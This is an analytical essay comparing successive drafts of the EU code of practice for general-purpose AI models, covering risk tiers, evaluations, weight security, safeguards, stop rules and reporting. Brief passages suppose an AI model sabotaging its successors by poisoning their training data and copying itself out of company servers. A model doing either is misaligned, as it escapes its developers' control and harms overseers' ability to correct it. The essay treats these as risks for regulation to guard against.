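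The chairs kept a role for numbers in the same draft by bringing back "systemic risk indicators", an idea from November that the December text had left out. These quantitative measures show how close a model is to a risk tier and serve as early warnings. For the risks on the code's list, companies had to use their best efforts to state their estimates in these terms, and to consider defining at least one indicator for each tier. A KPI would have shown whether a company had tested its model properly, while an indicator shows what the tests found. Indicators are closer to what the public cares about, but they mean little if the tests behind them were poor, which the quality KPIs would have helped to reveal.

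### Whether reporting could replace them

The chairs' claim to have sharpened the reporting Commitments is accurate, at least for the third draft, which moved reporting on implementation from a recital to a Commitment. In the December draft, signatories only "recognised" in the recital that it was important to report how they were implementing the code. The Commitment on notifications covered narrower matters, such as a model crossing the threshold for systemic risk or an update to the Framework. In the March draft, Commitment II.14 had signatories regularly notify the AI Office about their implementation of all the Commitments and Measures.

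But a report describes what a company did, while a KPI gives the company and the AI Office a standard for how much is enough. If a company reports that six of its ten evaluations were state of the art, that is useful to the AI Office, which must still decide whether six is acceptable. Without a KPI, the company might not calculate the figure at all. Reporting and KPIs would have worked best together, and the chairs did not explain why better reporting made targets unnecessary. The notifications Commitment then lost its own heading in the final text, so replacing KPIs with better reporting looks less favourable in July than it did in March.

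### The arguments after the removal

Public statements by providers or civil society groups about the KPIs themselves are hard to find. Most comments on their removal came from lawyers and trade bodies describing the new draft.

One concern was losing the means to show that companies were meeting their commitments. The day after the third draft came out, LexisNexis' *EU GPAI Code* (2025) described the removal of the KPIs as a change of course, because that had been their purpose. The chairs' answer was the stronger reporting, which provides information but no standard to judge it against.

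Two days later, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) gave a more favourable reading, presenting the change as part of a shift from prescriptive rules to results, with more freedom for companies in how they achieve the code's aims. The chairs had made a similar argument in December, preferring an "outcome-based approach" to safety mitigations because a fixed list might become outdated or even counterproductive. This argument applies well to a KPI that counts engineering hours, since hours are a poor measure of learning. But companies define their own criteria for when a risk is acceptable, as the LexisNexis article notes, so judging them by results puts less pressure on them than it would if someone else set the criteria.

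techUK (2025), a British trade association for the technology industry, called the dropping of KPIs "as a standalone element" a major change, and said that the wider reorganisation aimed to remove redundancy and make the text clearer. This is a fair defence of deleting the nine KPIs with a 100% target. It doesn't explain the loss of the 30-day deadline or the 10% target, which weren't duplicates of anything.

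Industry continued to complain after the KPIs were removed. *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, a post on the Computer & Communications Industry Association's blog, Disruptive Competition Project, warned that regulatory overreach could put signatories at a disadvantage, and called for a text that was "clear, practical, and proportionate". Practicality is a better argument against the KPIs than clarity, because some of them needed a lot of record-keeping, while a target of 80% is much clearer than a duty to use suitable methods.

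Civil society criticised the same draft from the opposite position. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in three of the working groups, warned that the draft's requirements "move further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". One of its main concerns was what companies had to disclose. KPIs would have improved disclosure only if companies had published their scores, which the second draft did not specifically require.

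None of this shows who wanted the KPIs removed. The chairs had specifically asked for feedback on them, so some responses to the second draft must have addressed them, but the chairs did not report what respondents said. Elsewhere in the third draft they often attributed changes to "stakeholder feedback", but they did not give that reason for removing the KPIs.

A shortage of time may partly explain why the KPIs were dropped. The European Commission had expected the third draft in the week of 17 February, but it came out on 11 March, less than eight weeks before the Act's deadline for the final code. To keep the KPIs, the chairs would have had to fix the ones that companies could game, justify the targets, and write KPIs for the nine Commitments that had none. Deleting them all was much quicker, and it also spared companies from having to calculate or meet any targets.

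## Risk assessment and model evaluation

Without KPIs, the quality of a company's testing depends on the wording of the Measures on risk assessment. The chairs rewrote almost all of these Measures between November and July, and a single draft often made them stricter in some ways and looser in others.

### The procedure, step by step

A company that signs the code first writes a Safety and Security Framework, its policy for managing systemic risk across all its models. Under Measure 1.1 of Samwald and colleagues' final chapter, the framework describes and justifies how much risk the company will accept, which mitigations it would need at each risk tier, and when it will run tests during development. It also sets out who is responsible for this work.

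The company then takes each model through four steps. Suppose it is about to release a model that is unusually good at programming. First, the company identifies cyberattacks as a risk and writes scenarios, such as a criminal gang using the model to break into hospital networks. Second, it analyses the risk by studying past attacks, testing the model on hacking tasks, and estimating how likely the gang is to succeed and how much damage it would do. Third, it compares the estimate with its limit, which might be that the model must not let an amateur carry out an attack that currently takes a professional. Fourth, if the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and starts again from the first step.

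Comparing results with a limit is most useful if the company set the limit before seeing the results. But under the final Measure 1.1, a company can confirm its Framework as late as two weeks before release, when it may already have most of its results. It can also revise the Framework later, but it must record what changed and why in a changelog and give the AI Office access to the new version within five business days. A company that raised its limit so that a model would pass would therefore leave a record, but these provisions don't forbid the change.

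The requirement to write risk scenarios became vaguer late in the drafting process. The March draft required companies to write at least one scenario for each risk, covering how the harm could come about and what might cause it. Under the July version, companies "will develop appropriate" scenarios and decide for themselves how many they need and how detailed to make them.

The main verb in the Measures also changed, from "will" in November to "commit to" in December, "shall" in March and "will" again in July. These changes matter little, because a company that signs promises to carry out the Measures whichever verb is used.

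### Which risks are on the list

Under the first draft, published in November, companies "will treat" six things as systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The second draft lists five, because the chairs moved automated AI research into a broader category called "loss of human oversight". They also removed disinformation and loss of trust in the media from the description of manipulation, and excluded intentional misuse from the description of discrimination. Under the third draft, in March, companies "shall select" every risk in Appendix 1.1, and under the final text, in July, they "will identify" those in Appendix 1.4. The duty to look beyond the list became stronger. The first draft says companies "may identify" other risks, while the third requires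 them to add any reasonably foreseeable risk that is specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. The final text sets out a structured process for finding unlisted risks, but companies have to assess one only if their own analysis identifies it, whereas they must assess every listed risk.

### The limit and who sets it

The company sets its own risk limit in all four texts. In the first draft, it "will categorise" dangerous capabilities and other sources of risk into tiers of severity. At least one tier must mark where the risk would be "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards".

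The European Commission's second draft replaced "intolerable" with "unacceptable", which made no obvious difference. More importantly, it added that companies would, where possible, define their tiers "on a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories", and that they would follow any guidance from the AI Office, including on what level of risk is unacceptable. Each company still chose its limit, but the AI Office would have had a way to influence it.

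By March the tiers had become part of wider "systemic risk acceptance criteria", which companies "shall describe and justify". The chairs removed the common scale because it conflicted with companies' freedom to define tiers differently. They also replaced the requirement to follow AI Office guidance with a requirement to align the criteria with best practices endorsed by recognised international bodies "or AI Office guidance where available". The "or" seems to let a company choose between them.

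The European Commission's third draft also made the limit more precise by requiring measurable tiers for the listed risks. The chairs gave two partial examples, without endorsing their content. In one, a model can fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state, at no more than the cost of human experts. A company should not let a model reach this tier without strong security. In the other, a model sabotages its successors by poisoning their training data, which the company should prevent entirely.

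Losing the common scale makes companies harder to compare. One company might set its limit at a model that helps amateurs attack a small business, and another at a model that can attack a national power grid unaided. Both limits are measurable and justifiable, but the second company accepts far more risk. A shared scale would have made the gap obvious. However, it would have been difficult to build while some companies defined their tiers by capabilities and others by expected harm. The words "where possible" also already allowed companies to avoid using it.

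In the final text, the Framework contains "a description and justification" of the acceptance criteria, including the tiers. The duty to set a limit is therefore much clearer than in the November draft, but it is a weaker check on how high the limit is than in the December draft.

### Forecasting the next tier

Companies also have to estimate when their models will reach higher tiers, so that they can prepare safeguards in time. Under the first draft, they would have forecast when a model would trigger their warning indicators. Later texts tied the forecast to the tiers instead, and the texts after December included fewer tiers in it.

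The requirements for forecasting methods became stricter in March and looser in July. Under the December text, companies "are encouraged" to design key tests that would help with forecasting, for example through scaling-law experiments. In these, companies train models of different sizes, measure how their scores rise with computing power, and extend the curve to a model that does not exist yet. Under the March text, companies "shall use best efforts" to adopt such techniques in tests for the highest tiers. They must also refine their estimates and check them over time, for instance against past trends. In the July text, the Measures on the Framework require companies only to keep the estimates up to date.

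Companies may also base their estimates on surveys and forecasts produced with other providers. This is sensible for general trends, but an industry average is a poor guide to a company whose next model is far ahead of the field. The final text still requires an estimate for the company's own models.

Overall, the forecasting duty became weaker, although companies now have to justify their estimates.

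### How good the tests have to be

Under the first draft, companies "will ensure best-in-class evaluations are run", but the chairs did not define "best-in-class". In the second draft, they replaced it with "state-of-the-art", which they defined by what most AI safety researchers would accept. Read literally, the new term is slightly less strict, since a method only has to be "amongst the best". But an AI Office official could apply a defined term more easily than an undefined one, so the change was mainly a clarification.

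The chairs moved the definition to a glossary in March and wrote that it now took account of industry consensus and AI Office guidance. A standard that partly depends on industry consensus can fall if companies all test less, although the reference to AI Office guidance offers some protection against this.

The third draft, published in March, was stricter about scientific quality. Under the December draft, companies would "aim to adhere" to the standards of peer review. The March draft required the results they reported to the AI Office to be at least as rigorous as a paper accepted by a major machine learning conference or a leading journal, though reviewers at such conferences often disagree about what is good enough.

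Testing teams had to include several people with relevant qualifications, such as a PhD, a published evaluation, or three years' experience in the field. The chairs suggested that at least 20 business days could indicate that a team had enough time for most tests. They said they had removed most of the evaluation KPIs because these were "vulnerable to specification gaming".

A model's score depends heavily on elicitation, meaning how testers draw out its abilities. Suppose one tester uses a single short prompt to ask a model to break into practice networks, and the model refuses. A second tester gives it better instructions, a command line and a hundred attempts. A third briefly retrains it so that it stops refusing. The same model could go from solving none of the tasks to solving half.

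In the November draft, the aim was to "fully elicit" a model's capabilities. The December draft only required companies to "appropriately elicit" them, using the best-known combination of techniques and matching what people who might misuse the model could realistically achieve. The third draft restored much of the original ambition by requiring companies to elicit "the upper limit" of current and reasonably foreseeable capabilities. But it kept the comparison with likely misusers, and the chairs stressed that some misusers would be unable to elicit a model's full capabilities.

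These two aims can conflict. If a company offers its model only through a monitored website, it can reasonably assume that a small gang cannot retrain it. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), anyone with enough skill can retrain it, and methods that only experts know today may be widely available in a year. The third draft partly dealt with this by requiring a safety margin that allowed for improvements after release.

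In the March draft, the chairs also dropped the December promise to roughly match the elicitation effort on leading non-safety projects, and they did not list this among their changes. The March draft does require enough staff, computing power and engineering support.

The second draft, released in December, also dropped a requirement for worst-case testing. The first draft had required companies to test a model both in a realistic product and in a system that would reveal its "maximum potential to pose systemic risks". The second covered only the company's planned use, but it added a rule that companies that don't build their own products on a model would use their licences to make customers test it. The chairs made this rule optional in March. By then, companies had to consider "reasonably foreseeable integrations", which is broader than their own plans but less demanding than a search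 for the worst case.

Companies don't always need the most advanced tests. The March draft accepted a simple but rigorous test if it conclusively ruled out some level of a risk. For example, if a model can't solve beginners' chemistry problems, there is little point in paying experts to spend weeks checking whether it can design a nerve agent. The final text keeps this idea in a recital, which calls for "at least the state of the art" in many cases, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. This is a sensible saving if companies apply the "conclusively" standard strictly.

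### When the checks take place

The table shows the main deadlines and intervals. "Effective compute" is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

| Stage | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework ready | updated as needed before training | before the final training run | at most 4 weeks after notifying the AI Office | at most 4 weeks after notifying the Commission, and 2 weeks before release |
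| During training | regular milestones, e.g. every four-fold rise in effective compute | pre-defined milestones, e.g. every two- to four-fold rise | milestones documented before training, e.g. the same rise, a development stage or a test score | "appropriate trigger points", with lighter tests |
| Before use or release | at key development and deployment decisions | before internal or external deployment | in particular before release | full assessment before release |
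| After release | at least every 6 months | at least every 6 months | flexible triggers | lighter tests and monitoring, with a full reassessment under certain conditions |

If effective compute grows 64-fold between the first check and the end of training, a company that checks at every four-fold rise will do three more checks, while one that checks at every doubling will do six. The second draft therefore allowed for more frequent checks than the first but didn't require them, since the four-fold and doubling intervals were only examples.

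The third draft was the strictest about training. Companies had to choose and document their milestones before training began, so they could not quietly skip one later. At each one, they had to assess whether the model might reach a tier for which they lacked adequate safeguards before the next milestone, and have those safeguards ready in time. They also needed a way to spot changes serious enough to justify a pause.

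In the final text, companies still describe and justify their trigger points in the Framework, but the text no longer includes compute figures. Triggers can be based on factors such as time, training compute, development stages or who has access to the model. The tests at these points can be automated and "need not adhere to Appendix 3", which contains the full testing standards. If the results are worrying, the company has to assess the model more thoroughly. Measure 1.2 has no equivalent of the March rule on preparing safeguards before the next milestone. The duty during training is weaker than in March, though simpler tests make it easier to check a model often.

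The final text also lets companies carry out a full assessment later. The second draft required one before a company deployed a model internally, but the only fixed deadline in the final text is release to the market. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for months after only lighter tests, unless those tests or its own trigger points led it to do more. This weakens the requirement significantly, because a model can be stolen, or act in ways its developers did not intend, before any customer has access to it.

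The deadline for the Framework also changed. Under Article 52 of the Act, a company has up to two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will meet the threshold for systemic risk. It then has four more weeks to confirm its Framework. A company with its first such model could therefore begin training without a Framework, whereas the second draft would have required one before the final training run began. The change does not affect companies that already have a Framework.

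The March draft removed the fixed six-month interval for reassessing models after release. Under the final text, companies monitor the model continuously and repeat the full assessment when certain conditions in Measure 7.6, part of the Commitment on Model Reports, are met.

The first draft, in November, required companies to check the Framework itself once a year. The December draft changed this to every six months, and the final text in July returned to every 12 months. The final text is still somewhat stricter than the first draft, because a company must check sooner if it has reasonable grounds, such as a serious incident or near miss, to believe that the Framework is no longer adequate or isn't being followed. If the company finds that it might not follow the Framework in future, it must also make a plan to prevent this.

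### Models similar to ones already judged safe

Companies often release many versions of a model, such as a smaller or cheaper one, and repeating every test for each version would be wasteful. All four texts therefore relax some requirements when a new model closely resembles an earlier one. However, a company could use a superficial resemblance to avoid testing a riskier model.

Under the first draft, knowledge about "very similar models" could reduce the depth of testing, and a recital referred to models that companies had already deployed safely. The second draft encouraged companies to use such knowledge. It counted two models as similar only if their architecture, training, capabilities, safeguards and use matched very closely, and if most AI safety researchers would expect "a very similar risk profile". This definition was clearer, but it did not require anyone to have found the earlier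 model safe. A company could therefore use a dangerous model to justify testing an equally dangerous second one less thoroughly.

The chairs fixed this in March. They introduced "safely derived models", which a company makes directly from a "safe originator model", for example by fine-tuning it or compressing it. The originator has to be on the market, have gone through the code's full process, meet the acceptance criteria and have no known serious flaws. The company also needs to know enough about how it works. The new model must then pass three tests:

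- Its scores on general benchmarks are no higher than the originator's, within a negligible margin.
- The company has not made changes that it intended, or could reasonably expect, to increase the model's capabilities or weaken its safeguards.
- The company foresees no new or different ways in which the model could cause systemic harm.

The chairs warned that too broad a definition could "open a big loop-hole" and asked for critical feedback. Their definition handles the obvious cases well, since it would include a compressed copy that scores slightly lower than the original but exclude a version with new tools for controlling computers.

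Harder cases depend on what the company can foresee. For example, it might fine-tune a model on biology papers and make it worse at mathematics and general knowledge but better at planning dangerous experiments. General benchmarks would not reveal the added danger, so the company would have to recognise it from the kind of training it had done. It should do so in this example, but the side effects of fine-tuning aren't always so predictable.

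Small differences could also add up, because the Measure does not prevent a derived model from becoming the originator for the next one. If each new version scores one point higher than the last and the company treats this as negligible, the tenth version scores ten points higher than the original. The ban on changes meant to improve capabilities would limit this, but a rule requiring companies to compare scores with the last fully tested model would have been safer.

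The Measure also does not limit how old the original tests can be. A model that seemed safe in January might look riskier in December, when testers have learned how to draw out more of its capabilities, and its derivatives would still be judged by the January result. Rules on reassessing models after release could address this, but only if the company notices that something has changed.

By July, the name for models that qualify for relief had changed again. A template for safety frameworks from METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, is based mainly on the final chapter and has a section headed "Similarly safe or safer models". The new term refers to how safe a model is rather than which model it came from. The conditions for relief had become considerably stricter between December and March, but the July wording appears to have relaxed at least the requirement that one model descend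 from the other. The final Measure 1.2 also allows companies not to repeat parts of a model's earlier assessments that "are still appropriate".

### Outside assessors before release

The first draft, from November, has companies "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", without defining "sufficient". The December draft has them "commit to having qualified external assessors conduct relevant parts" of the assessment, but only for risks where the company could not show that the model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or where it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. A company that could not find a qualified assessor after a good-faith search could use its own staff and explain why. This was clearer than the November wording but substantially weaker. The March draft made outside assessment the default again. Companies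 "commit to obtaining" it before release "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe", which is a stronger duty than December's because a company needed a reason to leave outsiders out. The final text keeps the requirement, with exemptions, but apparently only for model evaluations.

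## Safeguards, security and the decision to release a model

Once a company has assessed a model's risks, it must protect the model from theft and limit the harm that users can do with it. If the remaining risk is too high, the company must hold the model back. The drafts first became stricter on theft, while the firmest rule on holding a model back came only in the final text.

### Protecting the weights

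A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model without paying to train it. The company can't filter the thief's requests or close the thief's account, and a skilled thief can retrain the copy so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. The company also has no reliable way to get the copy back.

Under the European Commission's first draft, companies would describe how they protect unreleased model weights in proportion to the risk. The chairs gave examples, such as access controls, accredited security reviews and screening for insider threats, but set no minimum level of security. They asked readers which standards should apply to each tier of risk.

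Under the European Commission's second draft, companies would protect their model weights to at least SL3, a security level from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND. The draft describes the attackers they would have to stop as "highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors, including insider threats". These might include a professional criminal gang or an engineer bribed by a competitor. The chairs encouraged, but did not require, companies that expected attacks by states to aim for SL4 or above. They wrote that they believed SL3 was appropriate and that they anticipated feedback on it.

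The European Commission's third draft is stricter in most respects. Companies would commit to meeting "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent", where "or equivalent" gives them some room to use another benchmark. The Commitment now also includes achieving higher levels, under conditions set out in the Measures. The draft counts AI systems as well as people as possible insider threats, which covers a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's servers. It also explicitly extends protection to training data and training code.

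The final chapter no longer requires SL3. Instead, each company defines a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers it intends to keep out. In the Model Report, companies compare their security with existing guidance, and the chapter cites RAND's report only as an example of such guidance.

However, a company can't choose a security goal that covers only amateur attackers. The goal must cover attackers "including non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors", and the glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum required. It defines non-state external threats as attackers comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with major hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company.

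The second draft used the same two groups, non-state outside attackers and insiders, to describe SL3, so dropping the fixed security level changes less than it might seem. It does remove a published benchmark, though. An official could have compared a company's defences with RAND's level, but must now judge whether they would stop the attackers named in the company's goal.

The change matters more for attacks by states. The final text is stricter on these than the December draft, since a company that expects such attacks must include them in its security goal. But the duty depends on what the company expects, or at least on what the AI Office can show it should have expected, so a company with a very capable model could argue that no state was likely to target it.

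CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the final chapter as the "clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. That is a fair description of the detailed security controls in the appendix, but less so of the goal they are supposed to meet.

The final text is also narrower. The Commitment covers models and their physical infrastructure, and the rules on storage and access concern "unreleased model parameters" (weights). The Commitment no longer includes training code and algorithmic insights, which the March draft covered by name. An employee could take these to a rival and help it build a similar model without the weights. General protections such as network access controls would make this harder, but they are a weaker safeguard than a specific duty to protect these secrets.

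The second limit exempts a company from all the security rules for a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief has little to gain from stealing a model weaker than one available for free. But the text does not explain how to compare two models when one is worse than a free rival at mathematics and writing but better at finding software vulnerabilities. The second draft exempted only weights that the company had itself released or deleted.

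None of this falls below what the Act requires. Article 55 requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, and the final Commitment repeats that phrase almost word for word. The final Code returns to the law's general standard in the Commitment and keeps most of the detail below it.

### The security controls

Most of the controls in the second draft remain in Appendix 4 of the final chapter. The appendix contains 25 objectives, each with at least one listed control. For example, companies must be able to account for every copy of the weights, which they do by keeping a secure register of every device and place where they store them. The table shows where the two texts differ most.

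| Subject | Second draft | Final text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside security reviews | frequent, by an accredited third party | regular, as appropriate, if internal expertise is inadequate | looser |
| Encryption of stored weights | always | always, "as appropriate" | slightly looser |
| Storage on dedicated devices | required | not listed | looser |
| Review of software that can access the weights | by a security team | by a security team or an automated review | looser |
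| Checks on who has access | regular | at least every six months | tighter |
| Models that copy themselves out | no specific control | isolated environments around models | tighter |
| Tampering with training data | no specific control | checks for signs of tampering | tighter |
| Staff with access | background checks and training | the same, plus periodic integrity tests | tighter |

The change to outside reviews is the most serious loosening. The December draft would have required every company to have outsiders review its security. Under the final text, a company first judges whether its own experts are good enough, and a company with weak security may be especially slow to notice that they aren't.

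Final Measure 6.2 also lets a company replace a listed control with another that achieves the same objective, provided it justifies the substitution in its Model Report. In the second draft, each list began with "This will include, but is not limited to", so companies could add controls but not replace them. Suppose a listed control requires a company to keep its encryption keys on a particular kind of security chip, but its data centres use a separate, equally secure device. The second draft would have required the company to install the chips anyway. The final version lets it keep using its own device if it explains why that device is an adequate substitute.

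This flexibility is sensible because the objective stays fixed and the company has to justify its alternative. It does give the AI Office more work, because instead of simply checking that a company has installed a certain chip, the office needs an expert to judge whether the alternative is just as good.

The same Measure also lets companies introduce the controls in stages as a model becomes more capable, whereas the second draft applied all of them "from before training". The later rule saves money on securing early versions that nobody would want to steal, but a company that underestimates how fast its model is improving could end up with a highly capable model and inadequate security.

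### Safety mitigations and the case for leaving the choice open

Safety mitigations are safeguards that limit what a model will do for its users, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering its answers. The chairs never made any particular mitigation compulsory. The first draft lists three broad types as possibilities, the second lists six mitigations to consider, and the final version lists eight as examples. The additions include methods of making a model's reasoning visible and technology for making networks of AI agents safer, such as ways for models to identify themselves.

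The standard companies must meet changed more than the list did. In the second and third drafts, safety mitigations had to be "state-of-the-art". In the final text they have to be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose, "whether through best practices, the state of the art" or something more innovative. Best practices are the methods that providers of these models accept as best, and the glossary ranks the state of the art above them. A company could therefore argue that matching its competitors is enough. A recital adds that appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, which allows exceptions.

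The final text is stricter about whether safeguards work under attack. Safety mitigations must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for example against jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safety training). Companies must test this with state-of-the-art techniques, and the more their safety case depends on the safeguards, the more thorough the testing must be. For example, a company that claims its model is safe because it refuses to help with nerve agents must make a serious attempt to get the model to help. Companies must also describe the safeguards' limitations in the Model Report.

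A less noticed change weakened what companies must do about risk that is already below their own limit. The first draft asked them to describe how they would minimise risk beyond keeping it tolerable. The second draft, in December, had them mitigate it "appropriately" below the unacceptable level, and the third, in March, had them "further reduce systemic risk as appropriate". The final Commitment on safety mitigations requires only that the risk be acceptable. Suppose a model is just within a company's limit and a cheap filter would halve the remaining risk. All three drafts gave the company a reason to install the filter, but the final Commitment creates no clear duty to do so.

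The chairs defended their approach in the second draft by arguing that the field had few established solutions, so it made more sense to judge companies by the level of risk they achieved. They had a good point, because filters on a model's answers work well when the company runs the model on its own servers, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without them. The final text also mentions a safeguard that could backfire, since training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make later bad behaviour harder to identify. A law or code that required such training could do more harm than good.

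However, judging companies by results only works if someone can measure the results. Under the final text, the company itself estimates how much risk remains, and it may express the estimate as a word such as "moderate". Outside evaluators provide some check on the tests. But if the company overestimates its safeguards, its conclusion that the model is safe will rest on the same error. A compulsory filter would remain in place even if the company's estimate were wrong.

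The chairs could have followed the approach of the security appendix for safety too, by listing objectives, such as keeping instructions for chemical weapons from unvetted users, and a standard safeguard for each that companies could replace if they justified their alternative. An outdated safeguard would then do little harm, because a company could replace it. The chairs' argument is therefore a good reason not to make a fixed list compulsory, but a weaker reason to have no defaults. They may have treated the two subjects differently because cybersecurity has far more established standards.

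### When a company has to stop

Under the first draft, each company would write down the conditions under which it would stop developing or releasing a model. If those conditions were met, it could still proceed by improving its safeguards or "through the presentation of a cost-benefit analysis". For example, a company that found its model could help amateurs attack hospital networks despite its safeguards could have argued that the model's value to ordinary programmers outweighed the danger. The analysis had to be as rigorous as the severity of the risk demanded, and the company would include it in its report on the model.

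This option fitted poorly with another part of the same draft, which would have had companies plan their mitigations to keep risk below an intolerable level. A cost-benefit analysis would have been most useful to a company when its mitigations had failed to do that.

The chairs removed the option in December. Under Measure 13.2 of the second draft, a company that had decided to stop would have to improve its safeguards and then show through new assessments that the risk was below the unacceptable level before continuing. This was one of the most important ways the Code became stricter during drafting, but the chairs did not list it among the two "major changes" to this Commitment.

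Under the March Commitment, companies would compare a model's risks with their acceptance criteria "to inform the decision" on whether to proceed. This wording is fairly soft, since a comparison can inform a decision without settling it. The final Measure 4.2 is much firmer, stating that companies "will only proceed" with developing a model, putting it on the market or using it if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are too high, or will foreseeably become so soon, the company must first reduce them and repeat the assessment. Where necessary, it must keep the model off the market, restrict it or recall it.

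The rule also covers development and internal use, so a company that finds its partly trained model alarming can't just carry on and leave the question until release. But during development, the company may be relying on lighter tests that miss the problem.

Companies also set their own acceptance criteria, so a cost-benefit argument could return through those criteria. The final text doesn't expressly forbid a company from considering a model's benefits when it decides how much risk to accept, but the company would have to do this in its Framework and justify how the criteria keep the risk acceptable. That is harder to abuse than an analysis written after a model has failed, although companies can revise their Frameworks.

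### Whether anyone else has to approve a release

Under the November draft, companies would have to describe when their decisions "will have input or require authorisation from external actors", including the AI Office. This could mean that outsiders would have to approve some releases, or only that companies should disclose any approval they needed.

Under the second draft, companies would describe "if and when" outsiders had a say. In response to feedback, the chairs clarified that the Measure "does not require such involvement or authorisation". They did not say who had asked for this, but on the related subject of outside assessors they wrote that providers feared "a de facto pre-approval regime".

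The final text keeps the December position and does not require companies to get outside permission. A company's Framework describes whether outside actors, including governments, influence its decisions and by what process. The Model Report then covers whether they influenced the decision on that particular model, which makes the disclosure slightly more detailed than before.

The December change removed the stricter of two possible readings of the November draft, but it would be a stretch to call this dilution. The November draft never stated that a release needed approval, and Article 55 contains no approval step. The change gave certainty to companies that had hoped for it. Allowing the AI Office to block a launch in advance would have required a different law.

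### Releasing a model in stages

The second draft introduced a Measure on staged release, in which a company gives a model to a small group first and widens access as it learns how people use it. Companies would describe in their Frameworks "whether and how" they would stage a release, for instance by starting with vetted users, setting criteria for moving to the next stage and keeping the ability to restrict access again. They could also write that they would not stage it.

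By July, staging had become one of eight examples of safety mitigations. A company that uses it still has to describe it in the Model Report along with its other safeguards, but one that gives everyone access on the first day no longer has a specific duty to address staging in its Framework. The list also no longer includes the criteria for moving between stages.

This is a modest loosening, since the December draft required only a description, not a staged release. It matters most for models with downloadable weights. A company can switch off a hosted model that turns out to be dangerous, but once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, a promise to withdraw or recall the model is worth very little. A period of limited access may therefore be the last chance to find a problem and act on it. Both texts give delaying the public release of weights as an example, but neither requires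 it.

### Who is responsible inside the company

The first draft covered responsibility within the company in two sentences. Companies would give executives responsibility and resources for systemic risk, and would make the board or its equivalent responsible for oversight, "such as by establishing a risk committee".

The second draft more carefully separated the people whose work creates the risk, such as research and product teams, from those who manage and oversee it and those who independently check that the risk management works. This follows the Three Lines model, a standard approach in corporate auditing. Under one KPI, larger companies were to appoint a Chief Risk Officer "or equivalent" with a well-staffed team. Under another, part of the board's supervisory side was to oversee risk with the support of an internal audit function. Smaller companies could give the executive role to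 one individual.

The March draft kept the general duty to allocate responsibilities and resources across the company. It also made promoting a healthy risk culture, which the chairs had previously encouraged, part of the Commitment.

The final text mentions a Chief Risk Officer again, as an example. Measure 8.1 requires every company to define who oversees systemic risk, who manages it, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that it is adequate. A company can presume it has met the Measure if it follows a more detailed model. In that model, a board committee or other suitable independent body oversees the risk, and senior executives such as the head of research own the risks their work creates. At least one other executive, "e.g. a Chief Risk Officer", supports and monitors them. An internal audit function helps check the whole arrangement.

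The detailed model is stricter than the KPI in one respect, because the executive who monitors risk "must not also be responsible" for research, product development or other core business that may create that risk. The reason is that a head of product with a launch date to meet is a poor judge of whether to delay the launch.

But a company doesn't have to follow this structure. If it gives both jobs to the same person, it loses the presumption and has to persuade the AI Office that its arrangement is still suitable. A company that doesn't follow the structure also has to give internal auditors a role only "if available". The final wording is therefore much more demanding than the two sentences in the first draft, and about as demanding as the second draft, which mentioned the Chief Risk Officer only in a "potential" KPI.

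The separate requirement on resources is clearer than in any earlier text. The board must oversee how staff, money, information and computing power are allocated to the people responsible for risk. Computing power is a useful addition, since a risk team can't run serious tests on a large model without it.

Neither the KPI nor the final text gives the Chief Risk Officer a veto over a release. The company chooses who decides whether to release a model, and describes in the Model Report how that decision was made.

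## Reports, incidents and whistleblowing

The AI Office can't watch companies test their models, so it depends on what they send. The main document is the Model Report, in which a company records how it assessed one model and why it decided to release it. Between November and July this report became more detailed, but the latest date a company could deliver it moved from before the model's release to three weeks after. The public lost much more access to information than the AI Office did.

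### When the report is due

Under the European Commission's first draft, companies would send the AI Office each report "ahead of the decisions they pertain to", particularly before putting a new model on the market. The draft did not specify how far ahead, so a company could have sent its report an hour before the launch and gone ahead without waiting for an answer.

The European Commission's second draft required the report by the time of release and only encouraged companies to share it two weeks earlier. The chairs explained that providers worried that submitting a report "might suggest requiring approval before deployment". The draft also narrowed the duty from every systemic-risk model a company developed to those it put on the EU market, so a model kept inside the company would not have needed a report.

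The providers' worry is understandable. If officials had a report for two weeks and asked difficult questions, few companies would launch before answering them. But the chairs could have kept the advance copy and added that sending it was not a request for approval. They similarly clarified in the same draft that companies didn't need outsiders' permission to release a model. Because they changed the deadline instead, officials might first read the report when the model was already in use. This matters most for models with downloadable weights, which a company can't effectively recall.

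In the European Commission's third draft, the Commitment on Model Reports itself set no deadline for delivering them, but the draft gave the AI Office earlier information about each model through a separate document. Within four weeks of notifying the AI Office that a model met or would meet the threshold for systemic risk, a company would send the office an assessment of whether its Framework was adequate for that model. The assessment would include the risks the company had identified, its forecasts of the model's capabilities, any test results so far and its planned safeguards.

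The company would have to update this assessment at later milestones if significant risks arose during development, something material had changed, and it had not completed an assessment in the past 12 weeks. One example of a significant risk was the company using AI that made its own researchers five times as productive. Models that qualified as safely derived from an earlier one were exempt. The assessment was probably the most useful advance information in any of the four texts, since it could reach officials months before a release, when the company could still change its plans.

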